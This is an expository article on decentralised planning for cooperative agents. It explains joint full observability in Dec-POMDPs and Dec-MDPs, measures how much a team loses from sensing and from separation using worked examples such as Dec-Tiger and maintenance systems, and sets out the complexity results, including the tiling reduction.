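# Joint full observability in models of cooperative agents: what the assumption buys and what dropping it costs

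## What does it mean for the agents' joint observation to determine the state?

Joint full observability is the assumption that the agents' simultaneous observations together determine the current state of the world, even if no single agent knows it. Researchers in planning, control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that improve by trial and error) use it in models of teams that share one goal, such as exploration rovers, robot footballers or the controllers of a power grid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a sensor network in which each node covers only a small part of the scene but the nodes together cover all of it.

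The members of such a team can usually agree on a plan beforehand, but they must then carry it out separately, each using only its own observations. Joint full observability means that the team's combined observations determine the state, though each member may still know less than the team does collectively. Defining the assumption exactly requires a model of the team, and the usual one extends a model of a single decision-maker.

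### From one agent to a team

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one agent that acts over a series of steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a reward function and a horizon, which is the number of steps. At each step the agent sees the state and chooses an action, the world moves at random to a new state, and the agent collects a reward. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent that sees the state therefore does not need to remember the past, and its policy, or rule for choosing actions, need only map the current state and time step to an action.

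In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state. The probability of each observation depends on the agent's action and the resulting state. If the sensor is noisy or cannot tell two states apart, one observation is not enough, and the agent gains by remembering earlier ones. A lone agent can compress its memory into a belief, a probability for each state that it updates after every action and observation. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, explain that this belief also has the Markov property, so the agent can choose its actions from the belief alone.

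The decentralised version, the Dec-POMDP, is a model of a team with one shared reward, in which each agent chooses actions from its own observation history alone. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for two agents by these components:

- S, a finite set of states with a known starting state s₀;
- A₁ and A₂, the actions open to agent 1 and to agent 2;
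- P(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂;
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), a single reward for the whole team;
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the observations that each agent can receive;
- O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂), the probability that agent 1 observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂ after that move;
- T, the horizon.

Both agents act at the same time, and neither sees the other's action or observation. Oliehoek and colleagues also assume that the agents do not see the rewards as they come in. A reward can carry information about the state, so a modeller who wants the agents to have that information should include it explicitly in their observations.

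Each agent's local history is its sequence of observations (and actions) so far. A local policy maps every possible local history to an action, and a joint policy is one local policy per agent. Even tiny problems have many policies. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, an agent needs an action for the start, one for each of the two possible histories after one observation, and one for each of the four after two. These seven choices between two actions give 128 local policies per agent and 16,384 joint policies for two agents (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005, *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*).

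The value of a joint policy δ = ⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩ is the total reward the team can expect from it:

V(δ) = E[ R(s₀, a₁, a₂, s₁) + … + R(s_{T−1}, a₁, a₂, s_T) ],

where at every step a₁ is the action that δ₁ prescribes for agent 1's history at that point, and a₂ likewise for agent 2. The average runs over everything chance can do to the states and to the two streams of observations. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy of the highest value. Randomising cannot help, since Oliehoek and colleagues prove that some deterministic joint policy is always among the best. The awkward part is that neither half has a value by itself: how good δ₁ is depends on δ₂.

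### The condition

For a single agent, Bernstein and colleagues treat the MDP as a POMDP with a special kind of observation, one that reveals the state. The team version replaces the single observation with a pair. A Dec-POMDP is jointly fully observable if there is a mapping J from pairs of observations to states, J: Ω₁ × Ω₂ → S, such that

whenever O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) is greater than zero, J(o₁, o₂) = s′.

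If the pair (o₁, o₂) can occur when the world is in state s′, it cannot occur in any other state. A Dec-POMDP with this property is a decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP. Several pairs may still correspond to the same state.

A joint observation determines the state only if no other state could have produced it, so even a small chance of error violates the condition. Garrido-Merchán's example has two rescuers and a victim who is behind either the left door or the right. Each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. Both signals are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the rescuers can both receive "left" signals when the victim is on the right. After two "left" signals, the victim is behind the left door with probability 0.64/0.68, about 0.94, so no mapping J can recover the state from the signals with certainty. More accurate signals would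 meet the condition only if they were perfect, and then each rescuer would know the door without the other's signal.

Joint full observability itself lies in between, and it can hold even when neither agent alone learns anything about the state. Suppose we change the signals so that the first rescuer sees the result of a fair coin toss. The second sees the same face if the victim is on the left and the opposite face if the victim is on the right. Each rescuer alone learns nothing about where the victim is, but their two observations together determine it, because matching faces mean left and different faces mean right. The definition permits this because O gives the joint probabilities of the two observations, so they may depend on each other in any way.

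The definition also requires the agents' current observations alone to determine the current state. If one agent saw a necessary fact a step ago and nobody sees it now, the team could still work out the state by pooling its memories, but the model is not a Dec-MDP.

The property has several names. Bernstein and colleagues use "jointly observable", while Pynadath and Tambe (2011) use "collective observability" in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. Seuken and Zilberstein list joint full observability and collective observability as synonyms.

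### Two robots on a grid

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) uses the example "Meeting under Uncertainty" throughout, and it shows the levels of observability most clearly. Two robots try to meet on a two-dimensional grid. A move succeeds with some probability, and otherwise the robot stays where it was. Each robot observes its own coordinates but cannot see the other robot. Every action slightly lowers the team's reward, so the best joint policy is the one that brings the robots together fastest.

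Let the state be the two positions, s = [(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)]. Robot 1 observes (x₁, y₁), robot 2 observes (x₂, y₂), and J combines these observations into s, so the problem is a Dec-MDP. Neither robot knows the full state, though, so each has to act on a belief about its partner's position, based on their shared plan and the probability that a move fails. If some squares have room for only one robot, a robot on such a square also knows that its partner is elsewhere.

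Small changes to what the robots can sense move the problem from one level to another:

| Level | Condition | The robots |
|---|---|---|
| Full (or individual) observability | Each agent's own observation determines the whole state | Each robot sees both positions |
| Joint full (or collective) observability | The observations together determine the state | Each sees its own position, and the state is the two positions |
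| Local full observability | Each agent's own observation determines its own part of the state | Each knows for certain where it stands |
| Partial (or collective partial) observability | Something may stay hidden even from all the agents together | The state includes terrain that no robot can sense |
| Non-observability | The observations carry no information | Each robot always receives the same blank reading |

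Every fully observable problem is jointly fully observable, and every jointly fully observable problem is collectively partially observable in the sense of Pynadath and Tambe, who note that both inclusions are strict. They apply the term "collectively partially observable" to every problem, with no condition on the observations, whereas Seuken and Zilberstein reserve it for problems in which the combined observations do not determine the state. Under non-observability, the robots can do no better than follow a list of moves fixed in advance.

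Local full observability does not belong to the chain. It is about whether an agent is sure of its own part of the state, and it is easy to confuse with joint full observability because the meeting robots have both. Either can hold without the other. Take away each robot's positioning system and give it a camera that shows only where its partner is. The two observations still add up to the state, so the problem is still a Dec-MDP, but now neither robot knows where it is itself. Goldman and Zilberstein make the general point that the Dec-MDP definition constrains only the combination of the observations and leaves open what any one agent knows about its own situation. (They prove that this cannot happen when the agents' transitions and observations are independent of each other, a much more restricted class.)

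Local full observability can hold without joint full observability only if the state includes more than the agents' own parts. If the state consists only of the two robots' positions and each robot's observation determines its own position, the two observations together determine the state. If the state also includes something neither robot senses, such as loose sand under some squares, each robot still knows its own position, but the team no longer knows the full state.

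### What the modeller puts into the state

Whether joint full observability holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. In the sand example, the same two robots, with the same sensors on the same ground, are modelled by a Dec-MDP when the state is their two positions, but not when it also includes the terrain.

The Markov property limits what the modeller can leave out of the state. If the terrain is fixed and the planner knows it, it can go into the transition probabilities, where a sandy square just has a lower chance of a successful move. So can a disturbance drawn independently at every step, like a gust of wind. But if the terrain persists and nobody knows it, a robot's three failed attempts to leave a square are evidence about the ground there, and its chance on the fourth try depends on those failures as well as on where the robots are now. If the state contains only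 the two positions, the next state no longer depends on the current one alone, so the Markov property fails. The modeller then has to put the terrain in the state and give up joint full observability, or keep the simpler model as an approximation.

Any Dec-POMDP can also be turned into a Dec-MDP by redefining the state as the pair of local histories and each agent's observation as its own history so far. The two observations together are then the state. The probability of the next pair of histories depends only on the current pair and the actions, and if each reward is replaced by its expected value given the histories, every joint policy has the same expected return as before. The number of states now grows exponentially with the horizon, and the agents know no more about the world than they did, so the robots can still get stuck in sand that neither of them saw. The assumption therefore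 restricts the problem only when the modeller chose the state to describe the world, not to record what the agents have seen. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that some papers call joint observations or histories the "state", and he keeps the word for the true underlying state.

### Pooling the observations

J takes both observations as input, but no agent has both. We can see what the assumption offers by imagining a pooled controller, a single decision-maker that receives all the agents' observations at once and chooses all their actions.

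A controller that pools all the agents' observations faces a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP). Amato points out that an MPOMDP has the same components as a Dec-POMDP, and that the difference lies in the policies. A Dec-POMDP policy is a set of separate rules, each from one agent's history to that agent's action. An MPOMDP policy is one rule from the joint history to a joint action. The pooled controller is thus a single agent with many possible observations and actions, and it can keep a belief over states as any single agent can. Separate agents can't compute this joint belief because, as Oliehoek and colleagues explain, it requires everyone's actions and observations, which no agent has while the plan is running.

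Under joint full observability the controller's task becomes simpler still. It can use J to recover the state at every step and ignore the past, so its problem is a multiagent MDP (MMDP), an ordinary MDP whose actions are combinations of the agents' actions. The term MMDP also covers a team in which every agent sees the state. Once such a team has agreed on a rule from states to joint actions, each agent can easily carry out its part by observing the state. The agents in a Dec-MDP cannot do this, because none of them sees the state individually. The "MDP" in "Dec-MDP" refers only to what the agents observe together.

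### Measuring difficulty

Researchers compare these models by how hard it is to find the best policy, which they measure with complexity classes. The classes contain yes-or-no questions, so the planning problem becomes whether, for a given model and number K, some policy is worth at least K. P contains the questions a computer can answer in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer. PSPACE contains those it can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXP contains those it can answer in exponential time, and NEXP those for which it can check a proposed solution in exponential time, where the solution itself may be exponentially long. Each class contains the one before it. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP or even from PSPACE, or that EXP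 differs from NEXP, but P and EXP do differ, so the hardest problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently. Over a finite horizon, the MDP is P-complete. If the horizon is also shorter than the number of states, the POMDP is PSPACE-complete, the Dec-POMDP for two or more agents is NEXP-complete, and Bernstein and colleagues proved that the Dec-MDP is NEXP-complete too.

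## How much does a team lose when its members cannot pool what they see?

Complexity classes are about how hard it is to find the best plan. How much reward that plan earns is another matter, and so is how far it falls short of what a better-informed team could earn. To measure the shortfall we can compare three values for the same task:

- the known-state value, which is the most that a controller can expect if it sees the state and chooses everyone's actions;
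- the pooled value, which is the most that the pooled controller can expect from all the agents' observations;
- the separate value, which is the most that the agents can expect when each acts on its own local history.

The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

known-state value − separate value = (known-state value − pooled value) + (pooled value − separate value).

The gap between the known-state value and the pooled value is the loss from sensing, which arises because even the sensors' combined readings miss something. The gap between the pooled value and the separate value is the loss from separation, which arises because no agent has all the readings when it has to act.

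Under joint full observability, a controller that pools the agents' observations can always work out the state, so it loses nothing from imperfect sensing. The assumption does not limit how much the team loses when its members cannot pool what they see, because an agent with only its own observations cannot always work out the state.

### Two bits and one decision

Chance draws two fair bits. Agent 1 sees bit x₁, agent 2 sees bit x₂, and each then chooses 0 or 1. The team scores 1 if the XOR of the two choices (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) equals the AND of the two bits (1 only if both bits are 1), and otherwise it scores 0. So the agents should choose different numbers when both bits are 1 and the same number in the other three cases. (Physicists know this task as the CHSH game.)

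The two observations together are the state, so the task has joint full observability. A pooled controller sees both bits and always scores 1.

Separate agents need a rule f for agent 1 and a rule g for agent 2, each of which uses one bit only. To score 1 every time, the rules would have to satisfy four equations, where ⊕ stands for XOR:

- f(0) ⊕ g(0) = 0
- f(0) ⊕ g(1) = 0
- f(1) ⊕ g(0) = 0
- f(1) ⊕ g(1) = 1

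XORing all four equations gives 0 on the left, because every term appears twice and cancels, but 1 on the right, so no pair of rules can satisfy all four. The agents can satisfy at most three, which they do by always choosing 0, and randomising does not help. The separate value is therefore 0.75. The team's observations together determine the state exactly, so the loss from sensing is 0. The loss from separation is 0.25, a quarter of the maximum value.

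Next, suppose each sensor independently reports the wrong bit with probability 0.2, so that joint full observability fails. All four pairs of reports are still equally likely, and for each pair the pooled controller guesses the more probable value of the AND:

| Reports | Probability that both bits are 1 | Best guess for the AND | Probability that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
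| 1, 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0, 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 | 0.96 |

The pooled value is (0.64 + 0.84 + 0.84 + 0.96)/4 = 0.82. The separate agents can still score 0.75 by always choosing 0, because the AND is 0 three times in four. Other plans that reach 0.75 with perfect sensors now do worse. For example, the team scores 0.65 if agent 1 plays its report and agent 2 always plays 0.

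So the team gets 0.75 with either perfect or noisy sensors. With perfect sensors, the whole shortfall of 0.25 comes from separation, while with noisy ones 0.18 comes from sensing and 0.07 from separation. If the error rate rises to about 0.29, the chance that both bits are 1 is no more than one half, even when both reports are 1. The pooled controller then also can do no better than always guess 0, and the loss from separation disappears.

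Noise does not generally shrink the loss from separation. In a task where each agent has to match its own bit and the team scores 1 only if both succeed, separate agents and a pooled controller both score 1 with perfect sensors. With the 0.2 error rate, each agent succeeds with probability 0.8, so the separate agents score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Neither agent's report carries information about the other's bit, so the pooled controller also scores 0.64 and the whole loss comes from sensing.

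A team can also lose by not pooling its signals when those signals are noisy. In the rescue example, each of the two rescuers has a private signal that points to the victim's door with probability 0.8. Suppose the team scores 1 only if both open the right door. If the signals were perfect, each rescuer would know the door and pooling would add nothing. With the noisy signals, the best separate plan is for each rescuer to follow their own, which works with probability 0.64. A controller that sees both signals sends both rescuers to the same door. It is right whenever both signals are correct (probability 0.64) and half the time when they disagree (probability 0.32), so it succeeds with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

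| Task | Sensors | Known state | Pooled | Separate | Loss from sensing | Loss from separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR must equal AND | perfect | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| XOR must equal AND | wrong 20% of the time | 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Each matches its own bit | perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each matches its own bit | wrong 20% of the time | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
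| Both open the right door | perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both open the right door | wrong 20% of the time | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The loss from not pooling observations depends on whether an agent would act differently if it knew what its partner had seen. Joint full observability does not determine whether it would.

### Ordering the values

Neither loss can be negative, because a better-informed decision-maker can always imitate a worse-informed one. The pooled controller can take the actions that the agents' local policies would choose. A controller that sees the state can simulate observations using the probabilities in O and then follow the pooled controller's plan.

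Oliehoek and colleagues add a fourth case between the pooled controller and the separate agents. Here every agent learns all the others' observations one step late, so when it acts it knows the team's whole history up to the previous step plus its own newest observation. (Delayed sharing is also a practical remedy for separation, but here it serves as a halfway point.) They prove that, for any Dec-POMDP,

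no sharing ≤ shared one step late ≤ pooled ≤ known state.

The proof covers all the cases with one model, in which agents share their observations after a delay of k steps. The delay is zero for the pooled controller and as long as the whole task for a team that never shares. Increasing the delay can never raise the value.

Their numbers come from Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem. Two agents stand in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step each agent listens or opens a door, without seeing what its partner does or hears. When both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and the team pays 2 points. If both open the treasure door the team gets 20. If both open the tiger's door it loses 50, and if only one does, it loses about 100. After anyone opens a door, chance places the tiger afresh. Oliehoek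 and Vlassis, in *Q-value Heuristics for Approximate Solutions of Dec-POMDPs*, report all four values for a task of three steps:

| What the agents know when they act | Value |
|---|---|
| The state, from the second step on | 38 |
| All observations so far | 13.02 |
| All observations up to the previous step, and their own newest one | 8.82 |
| Their own observations only | 5.19 |

The team gets 38 by listening once for −2 and then collecting 20 twice. The state is hidden at the first step because nobody has observed anything yet. From then on it is visible, as it would be to a pooled controller under joint full observability.

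The loss from sensing is therefore about 25 points, and the loss from separation is about 7.8. A one-step delay in receiving observations accounts for 4.2 of those 7.8 points, and never receiving them accounts for the other 3.6.

Separate agents score lower because they open the treasure door together less often. The pooled controller's best plan is to listen twice, which gives it four signals, and then open the door away from the majority, or listen again if the signals are tied. Both agents then open the treasure door with probability 0.89. Separate agents each have only their own two signals, and their best plan is to open a door only if both signals agree. They both open the treasure door with probability 0.85⁴, or 0.52. The rest of the time, at least one of them is still listening or has opened the wrong door.

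Ignoring these losses leads to bad plans as well as overoptimistic forecasts. For a four-step Dec-Tiger, Oliehoek and colleagues built a plan one step at a time and scored each choice as if the team would see the state from the next step on. That assumption makes gathering information look nearly pointless, so the resulting plan has an agent open a door after hearing the tiger twice on the same side. Its expected reward is 3.19. The best plan waits for three signals that agree and has an expected reward of 4.80, which is less than the 5.19 for three steps because the extra step lowers the reward by more than the extra signal raises it. Scoring by the pooled value found the best plan, but that method gives no credit to actions that help agents learn what their partners have seen, since a pooled controller already has that information.

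The same paper used each value as an upper bound in an exhaustive search for the best four-step plan, where a looser bound lets the search discard fewer candidates. The search examined 37.5 billion partial plans in five days with the known-state value, and 301 million in 53 minutes with the one-step-late value. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) similarly adds the pooled value as a constraint in the optimisation problem that defines the best joint policy.

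For longer tasks, figures exist only for the middle of the ordering. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*, compared the pooled value with the one-step-late value on Dec-Tiger and OneDoor. In OneDoor, two robots must pass each other through a single doorway. Each senses only roughly how many walls surround it and cannot see the other, and the team loses 10 points whenever they occupy the same square.

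| Task | Steps | Pooled | One step late | Lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 5 | 26.81 | 10.68 | 16.13 |
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 60.29 | 34.59 | 25.70 |
| Dec-Tiger | 15 | 93.59 | 53.16 | 40.43 |
| OneDoor | 10 | 0.140 | 0.0796 | 0.060 |

The five-step values are exact and the others come from an approximate solver. A one-step delay lowers the pooled value by 60% in the five-step Dec-Tiger and by about 43% in the other three rows. Agents that never share can do no better than this, so these are minimum estimates of what they lose. I would not read much into the percentages, though, because adding a constant to every reward changes them but not what the agents do. This makes them hard to compare across tasks.

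### A price measured on maintenance problems

Percentages mean more when the task is to minimize cost, because cost has a natural zero. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) studies systems of four deteriorating components, each managed by one agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step, its agent does nothing, inspects it or repairs it. Inspections are noisy, and without one the agent learns nothing new, so the problem lacks joint full observability.

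The series system works only if all four components work, while the parallel system needs just one. The team pays for inspections and repairs, plus a large penalty multiplied by the probability that the whole system fails.

A system with four components is small enough for SARSOP, a solver for single-agent POMDPs, to compute a near-optimal plan for a controller that pools the agents' observations. Bhustali and colleagues define the price of decentralization as the extra cost of the agents' plan, as a percentage of the pooled plan's cost. Both plans rely on the same noisy inspections, so the price does not include the loss from that noise.

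Each learning method was trained ten times, and its best run was kept. The average loss from not pooling observations was 0.3% in the series system and 10.3% in the parallel one. The best method in the parallel system was IACC-PS, with a loss of 6.3%. Its agents learn with a shared evaluator but act on their own information. Two of them repaired their components every five steps, at staggered times and without ever inspecting them, while the other two let theirs fail.

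It is tempting to read 10.3% as the loss from separation, but the figure mixes missing information with failures of learning, as Bhustali and colleagues themselves point out. A learned plan can cost more than the pooled plan because the agents lack information, or because the algorithm did not find the best plan for the information they had. Their own results contain good evidence that the learning failures are large:

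| Components that must work | Pooled baseline cost | Average price | DCMAC | IACC-PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (series) | 747.54 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.93 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.59 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 50.41 | 10.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% |

DCMAC gives every agent the whole team's information and splits up only the choice of actions. Agents who all have the same information could carry out the pooled plan exactly, so missing information cannot explain any of DCMAC's 6.8% loss. The 10.3% average includes DCMAC; the other six methods average 10.9%. In the system where three of four components must work, two methods that train a single pooled controller lost 2.6% and 2.9%, more than the agents lost on average.

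They also ran the Climb Game, which isolates the learning failure. Two agents each choose among three actions and observe nothing, so being unable to pool observations loses them nothing. The best pair of actions earns 11 a round, but a mismatch can lose 30. DCMAC consistently settled on a safer pair worth 7, and IACC-PS often did the same.

Still, some of the rise from series to parallel is probably a real loss from separation. In a series system, an agent should maintain its component more or less regardless of the others, much like the agents that each match their own bit. But in a parallel system, whether a repair is worthwhile depends on the condition of components the agent cannot see.

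If the baseline is optimal, the loss from separation in the parallel system is at most 6.3%, because the best separate plan has a cost no higher than that of the plan IACC-PS found. The loss could be larger if the true optimum is nearer SARSOP's approximate lower bound on the pooled cost, which is 43.67, some 13% below the baseline's 50.41.

A lower bound on the loss requires an upper bound on how well any separate plan could do. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, compute such upper bounds for long tasks. They found that the known-state value was too loose and the pooled value took too much computation, so they bound the separate value by assuming that the agents learn the state every few steps. On Box Pushing, a benchmark with up to 100 steps, they found plans within 1% of this bound. That 1% is the remaining uncertainty about the separate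 value; calculating the loss from separation also requires the pooled value. Wherever the bound is below the pooled value, the team loses at least the difference, however well it learns.

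## Does the assumption make planning easier in general?

For a pooled controller, joint full observability turns a PSPACE-complete POMDP into a P-complete MDP. Separate agents get no such relief in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of agents from two upwards, their problem is NEXP-complete with or without the assumption:

| Who acts | With joint full observability | Without it |
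|---|---|---|
| One controller with all the observations | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more separate agents | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |

Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in the bottom row. If EXP and NEXP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time. The theorem strengthened a 1980s result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, who noted that decentralised control is at least NP-hard because even a simple decision shared by two decision-makers is NP-complete.

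The bottom row, like the PSPACE result, assumes that the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Because the transition table lists every state, this keeps the horizon no larger than the input. Without the assumption, the horizon could be exponential in the length of the input, since twenty binary digits are enough to write a horizon of a million steps. Membership in NEXP depends on the assumption, because an exponential horizon would make the number of possible histories doubly exponential, and writing down a policy would take too long. Hardness holds without it, because allowing longer horizons still includes every short-horizon problem.

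### Checking a plan in exponential time

To show that the team's problem is in NEXP, we need a way to check a joint policy in exponential time. An agent with |Ω| possible observations has |Ω|ᵗ possible histories after t steps, so its policy for T steps is a list of fewer than |Ω|ᵀ actions (if |Ω| is at least two), which is at most exponentially long. To check a joint policy, the computer combines the agents' policies into one rule from joint histories to joint actions. It then computes the probability of each state after each joint history and adds up the expected rewards. The number of joint histories is also exponential, so the check takes exponential time.

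The hard part of planning is finding the policy. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, an agent's policy has 1,023 entries, one for each possible observation history, which leaves about 10³⁰⁸ policies to choose from. Joint full observability requires the agents' combined observations to determine the state, but each agent still has just as many histories to plan for, so the number of policies stays the same.

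### Two agents and a tiled board

Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is as hard as anything in NEXP by starting from TILING, a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. Its input is a board size n, a set of tile types, and two lists of permitted neighbours, one horizontal and one vertical. The question is whether tiles can fill the n × n board without breaking these rules, starting with tile 0 in the corner. Because the input gives n in binary, the tiling can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle. Eleven digits, for example, describe a board with 1,024 rows and about a million squares.

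A joint policy has an entry for every history, so it is large enough to encode a tiling. The reduction therefore builds a team problem in which the agents can avoid all penalties only if they have agreed on a valid tiling beforehand. Each agent must answer questions about the tiling without seeing the other's questions or answers.

The first version of the paper, which Bernstein and colleagues published in 2000, gives a simple way to encode a tiling problem as a Dec-POMDP. The environment draws two squares at random, one bit at a time, and shows one square to each agent. Each agent then names a tile. The team loses a point if the squares are the same and the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles may not be neighbours, or if agent 1 has the corner and does not name tile 0. Storing both squares in the state would require exponentially many states, so the state keeps only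 a running record of how the squares are related. Neither agent sees that record, so each has to answer as if its partner might have the same square or any neighbouring one. The team can expect a score of zero only if a valid tiling exists.

This construction fails under joint full observability, because the agents' observations would have to reveal the relation between the squares before the agents name their tiles. If agent 1 can see this relation, the agents can pass every test even when no valid tiling exists. For example, suppose the tiles are 0 and 1, side-by-side tiles must differ, and any tile below another must be a 1. No board larger than one square has a valid tiling, because the top row starts 0, 1 and the row below it would have to start 1, 1. The agents can still pass with the following strategy. Agent 2 names 0 for the corner and 1 for every other square. Agent 1 names 0 if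 it has the corner or the square immediately to the left of agent 2's, and 1 otherwise. Splitting the record between the agents, as in the coin-toss example, does not obviously help, since the two answers could still depend on it jointly.

The 2002 version of the paper solves this by changing the order of events. The agents name their tiles first, and only afterwards does the state come to contain the relation between the squares. The problem has five phases:

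1. **Select** (one step). For each agent, the environment picks one position in the binary address of that agent's square and fixes the value of that bit. It shows each agent the position and value for its partner's address, and nothing about its own.
2. **Generate** (2 log n + 1 steps, with logarithms to base 2). The environment draws the rest of both addresses and shows each agent its own, bit by bit. The state retains only the two selected bits.
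3. **Query** (one step). Each agent names a tile. The state stores both, and each agent sees its own.
4. **Echo** (2 log n steps). The agents repeat their addresses bit by bit, and the team loses a point if either gets its selected bit wrong. As the bits come in, the state records how the two squares are related, and both agents can see this.
5. **Test** (one step). The team loses a point if the tiles break a rule that applies to the two squares.

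Everything in the state is now visible to at least one agent. Both agents see how the squares are related, but too late to change their tiles. Each selected bit is visible to the agent that doesn't have to repeat it.

Bernstein and colleagues illustrate this on a 4 × 4 board, where the process takes 12 steps. Agent 1 has the square at column 1, row 1 (counting from zero), and agent 2 has the square to its right. Their addresses, with the lowest bit of each coordinate first, are 1010 and 0110. The environment has selected agent 1's third bit and agent 2's second. Agent 1 names tile 0 and agent 2 names tile 1, both repeat their addresses correctly, and the state shows that the squares are side by side. The team loses nothing, because the rules allow tile 1 to the right of tile 0.

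If a valid tiling exists, the agents can memorise it, repeat their addresses honestly and score zero. The other direction takes more work. No reward is ever positive, so a plan with an expected score of zero can never lose a point under any circumstances. Bernstein and colleagues derive three facts about such a plan:

- The agents always repeat their addresses correctly. Neither agent knows which of its own bits the environment will check, so any lie has some chance of costing a point.
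- Their answers define a single tiling. An agent sees one bit of its partner's address, and if this matches the same bit of its own, the partner may have the same square. The agent must then name the tile that the partner would name for that square. All such answers therefore depend only on the square.
- That tiling is valid. The addresses of two neighbouring squares always share at least one bit. If the environment selects that bit for both agents, each must answer from the common tiling, and the test then compares the two tiles.

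So the best expected score is zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The construction has two agents and joint full observability, and its size is polynomial in the size of the puzzle. A fast planner for two-agent Dec-MDPs could therefore be used to solve every problem in NEXP quickly.

### An observer who can do nothing

There is a much easier way to see that joint full observability cannot help in general, provided we may add an agent. Take any Dec-POMDP and give the team a new member who sees the state perfectly but has only one action, which affects neither the transitions nor the rewards. For a two-agent problem, leaving out the new agent's only action, the new observation probabilities are

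O′(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂, o₃) = O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂) if o₃ = s′, and 0 otherwise.

The joint observation now determines the state, because J can return o₃, so the new problem is a Dec-MDP. But the original agents see what they saw before, the observer has only one policy, and each joint policy has the same value as in the original problem. An algorithm for three-agent Dec-MDPs would therefore solve every two-agent Dec-POMDP.

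The observer also changes how the loss divides between sensing and separation. In the three-step Dec-Tiger, the team loses about 25 points from sensing and 7.8 from separation. With an idle observer who can see where the tiger is, a pooled controller could earn 38, but the separate agents still earn 5.19 because the observer can't tell the two at the doors what it sees. The loss from sensing is then zero and the loss from separation is 32.8.

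This construction explains why the 2000 paper proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete for two or more agents, but Dec-MDPs only for three or more. The construction adds an idle observer, so it turns a two-agent Dec-POMDP into a three-agent Dec-MDP. To get a two-agent Dec-MDP, we would have to start with one agent, which is a POMDP. Since POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, this shows only that two-agent Dec-MDPs are PSPACE-hard. Bernstein and colleagues left open whether the two-agent case was easier, and the five-phase reduction later showed that it was not.

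Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable under several ways of adding up the rewards, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy reaches a given value. Adding an idle observer to a POMDP makes it a two-agent Dec-MDP, so infinite-horizon Dec-MDPs are undecidable too.

### Settling for a nearly optimal plan

Undecidability is less of an obstacle if later rewards count for less. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm for discounted problems that gets within any chosen ε of the best value in finite time. Discounting makes the distant future almost worthless, so a planner can also simply cut it off. If each reward is worth γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier, and no reward is larger than c in either direction, then a horizon of

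ℓ = ⌈log_γ((1 − γ)ε/c)⌉

steps is long enough, according to Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*. With γ = 0.9, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 66 steps. All the rewards after that change a plan's value by less than 0.01.

The planner still has to solve the finite problem. It may be very hard to find out whether a perfect plan exists, but the tiling reduction does not show that a nearly perfect one is hard to find. In the 2000 version, any given pair of squares comes up with probability 1/n⁴, so if the best tiling of a board with 1,024 rows contains a single clash, agents who follow it lose less than a trillionth of a point on average.

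Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that finding an ε-optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP is also NEXP-hard. Koops (2024), in *A\* Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, concludes that no efficient method can always produce a policy together with an upper bound on the optimal value that is within a fixed factor of the policy's value. Adding the idle observer extends this hardness to Dec-MDPs with one more agent, because it leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

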